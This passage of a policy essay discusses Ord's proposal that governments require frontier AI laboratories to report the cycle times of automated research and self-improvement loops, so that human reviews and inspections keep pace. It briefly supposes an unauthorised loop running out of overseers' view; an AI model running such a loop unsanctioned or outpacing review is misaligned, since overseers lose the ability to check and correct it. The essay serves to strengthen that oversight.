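If a laboratory has permitted a loop, how long it can run unnoticed depends on how often people review the changes and test the system again. Being able to halt it faster doesn't shorten that time, because nobody is trying to stop it. With weekly reviews, autoresearch would run about 2,000 experiments and keep nearly 60 changes between reviews, which people could still check. If the loop were 100 times faster, they would have almost 6,000 changes to check every week.

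### Reporting cycle times

Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their current cycle times, especially the times for a round of pretraining and a round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

In Ord's analysis, monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% and then 30% needn't be heading for infinity if cycle times have stopped shrinking. Reports would show whether cycle times have stopped shrinking or how quickly they are falling. Even if cycle times settled at a constant minimum, the process could be dangerous. If self-improvement made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, a decade of progress would take only a year.

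A useful report would include the average gain per cycle and the share of changes kept as well as cycle times, because a laboratory might report much shorter cycles after switching to small changes that achieve little. Laboratories can report only the loops they know about, so the rule wouldn't reveal an unauthorised one.

Regulators could use the reports to decide how often to inspect permitted loops. If a laboratory shortened its frontier training runs from three months to nine days, an inspector who came every three months would find a model ten generations newer than the one at the last visit.
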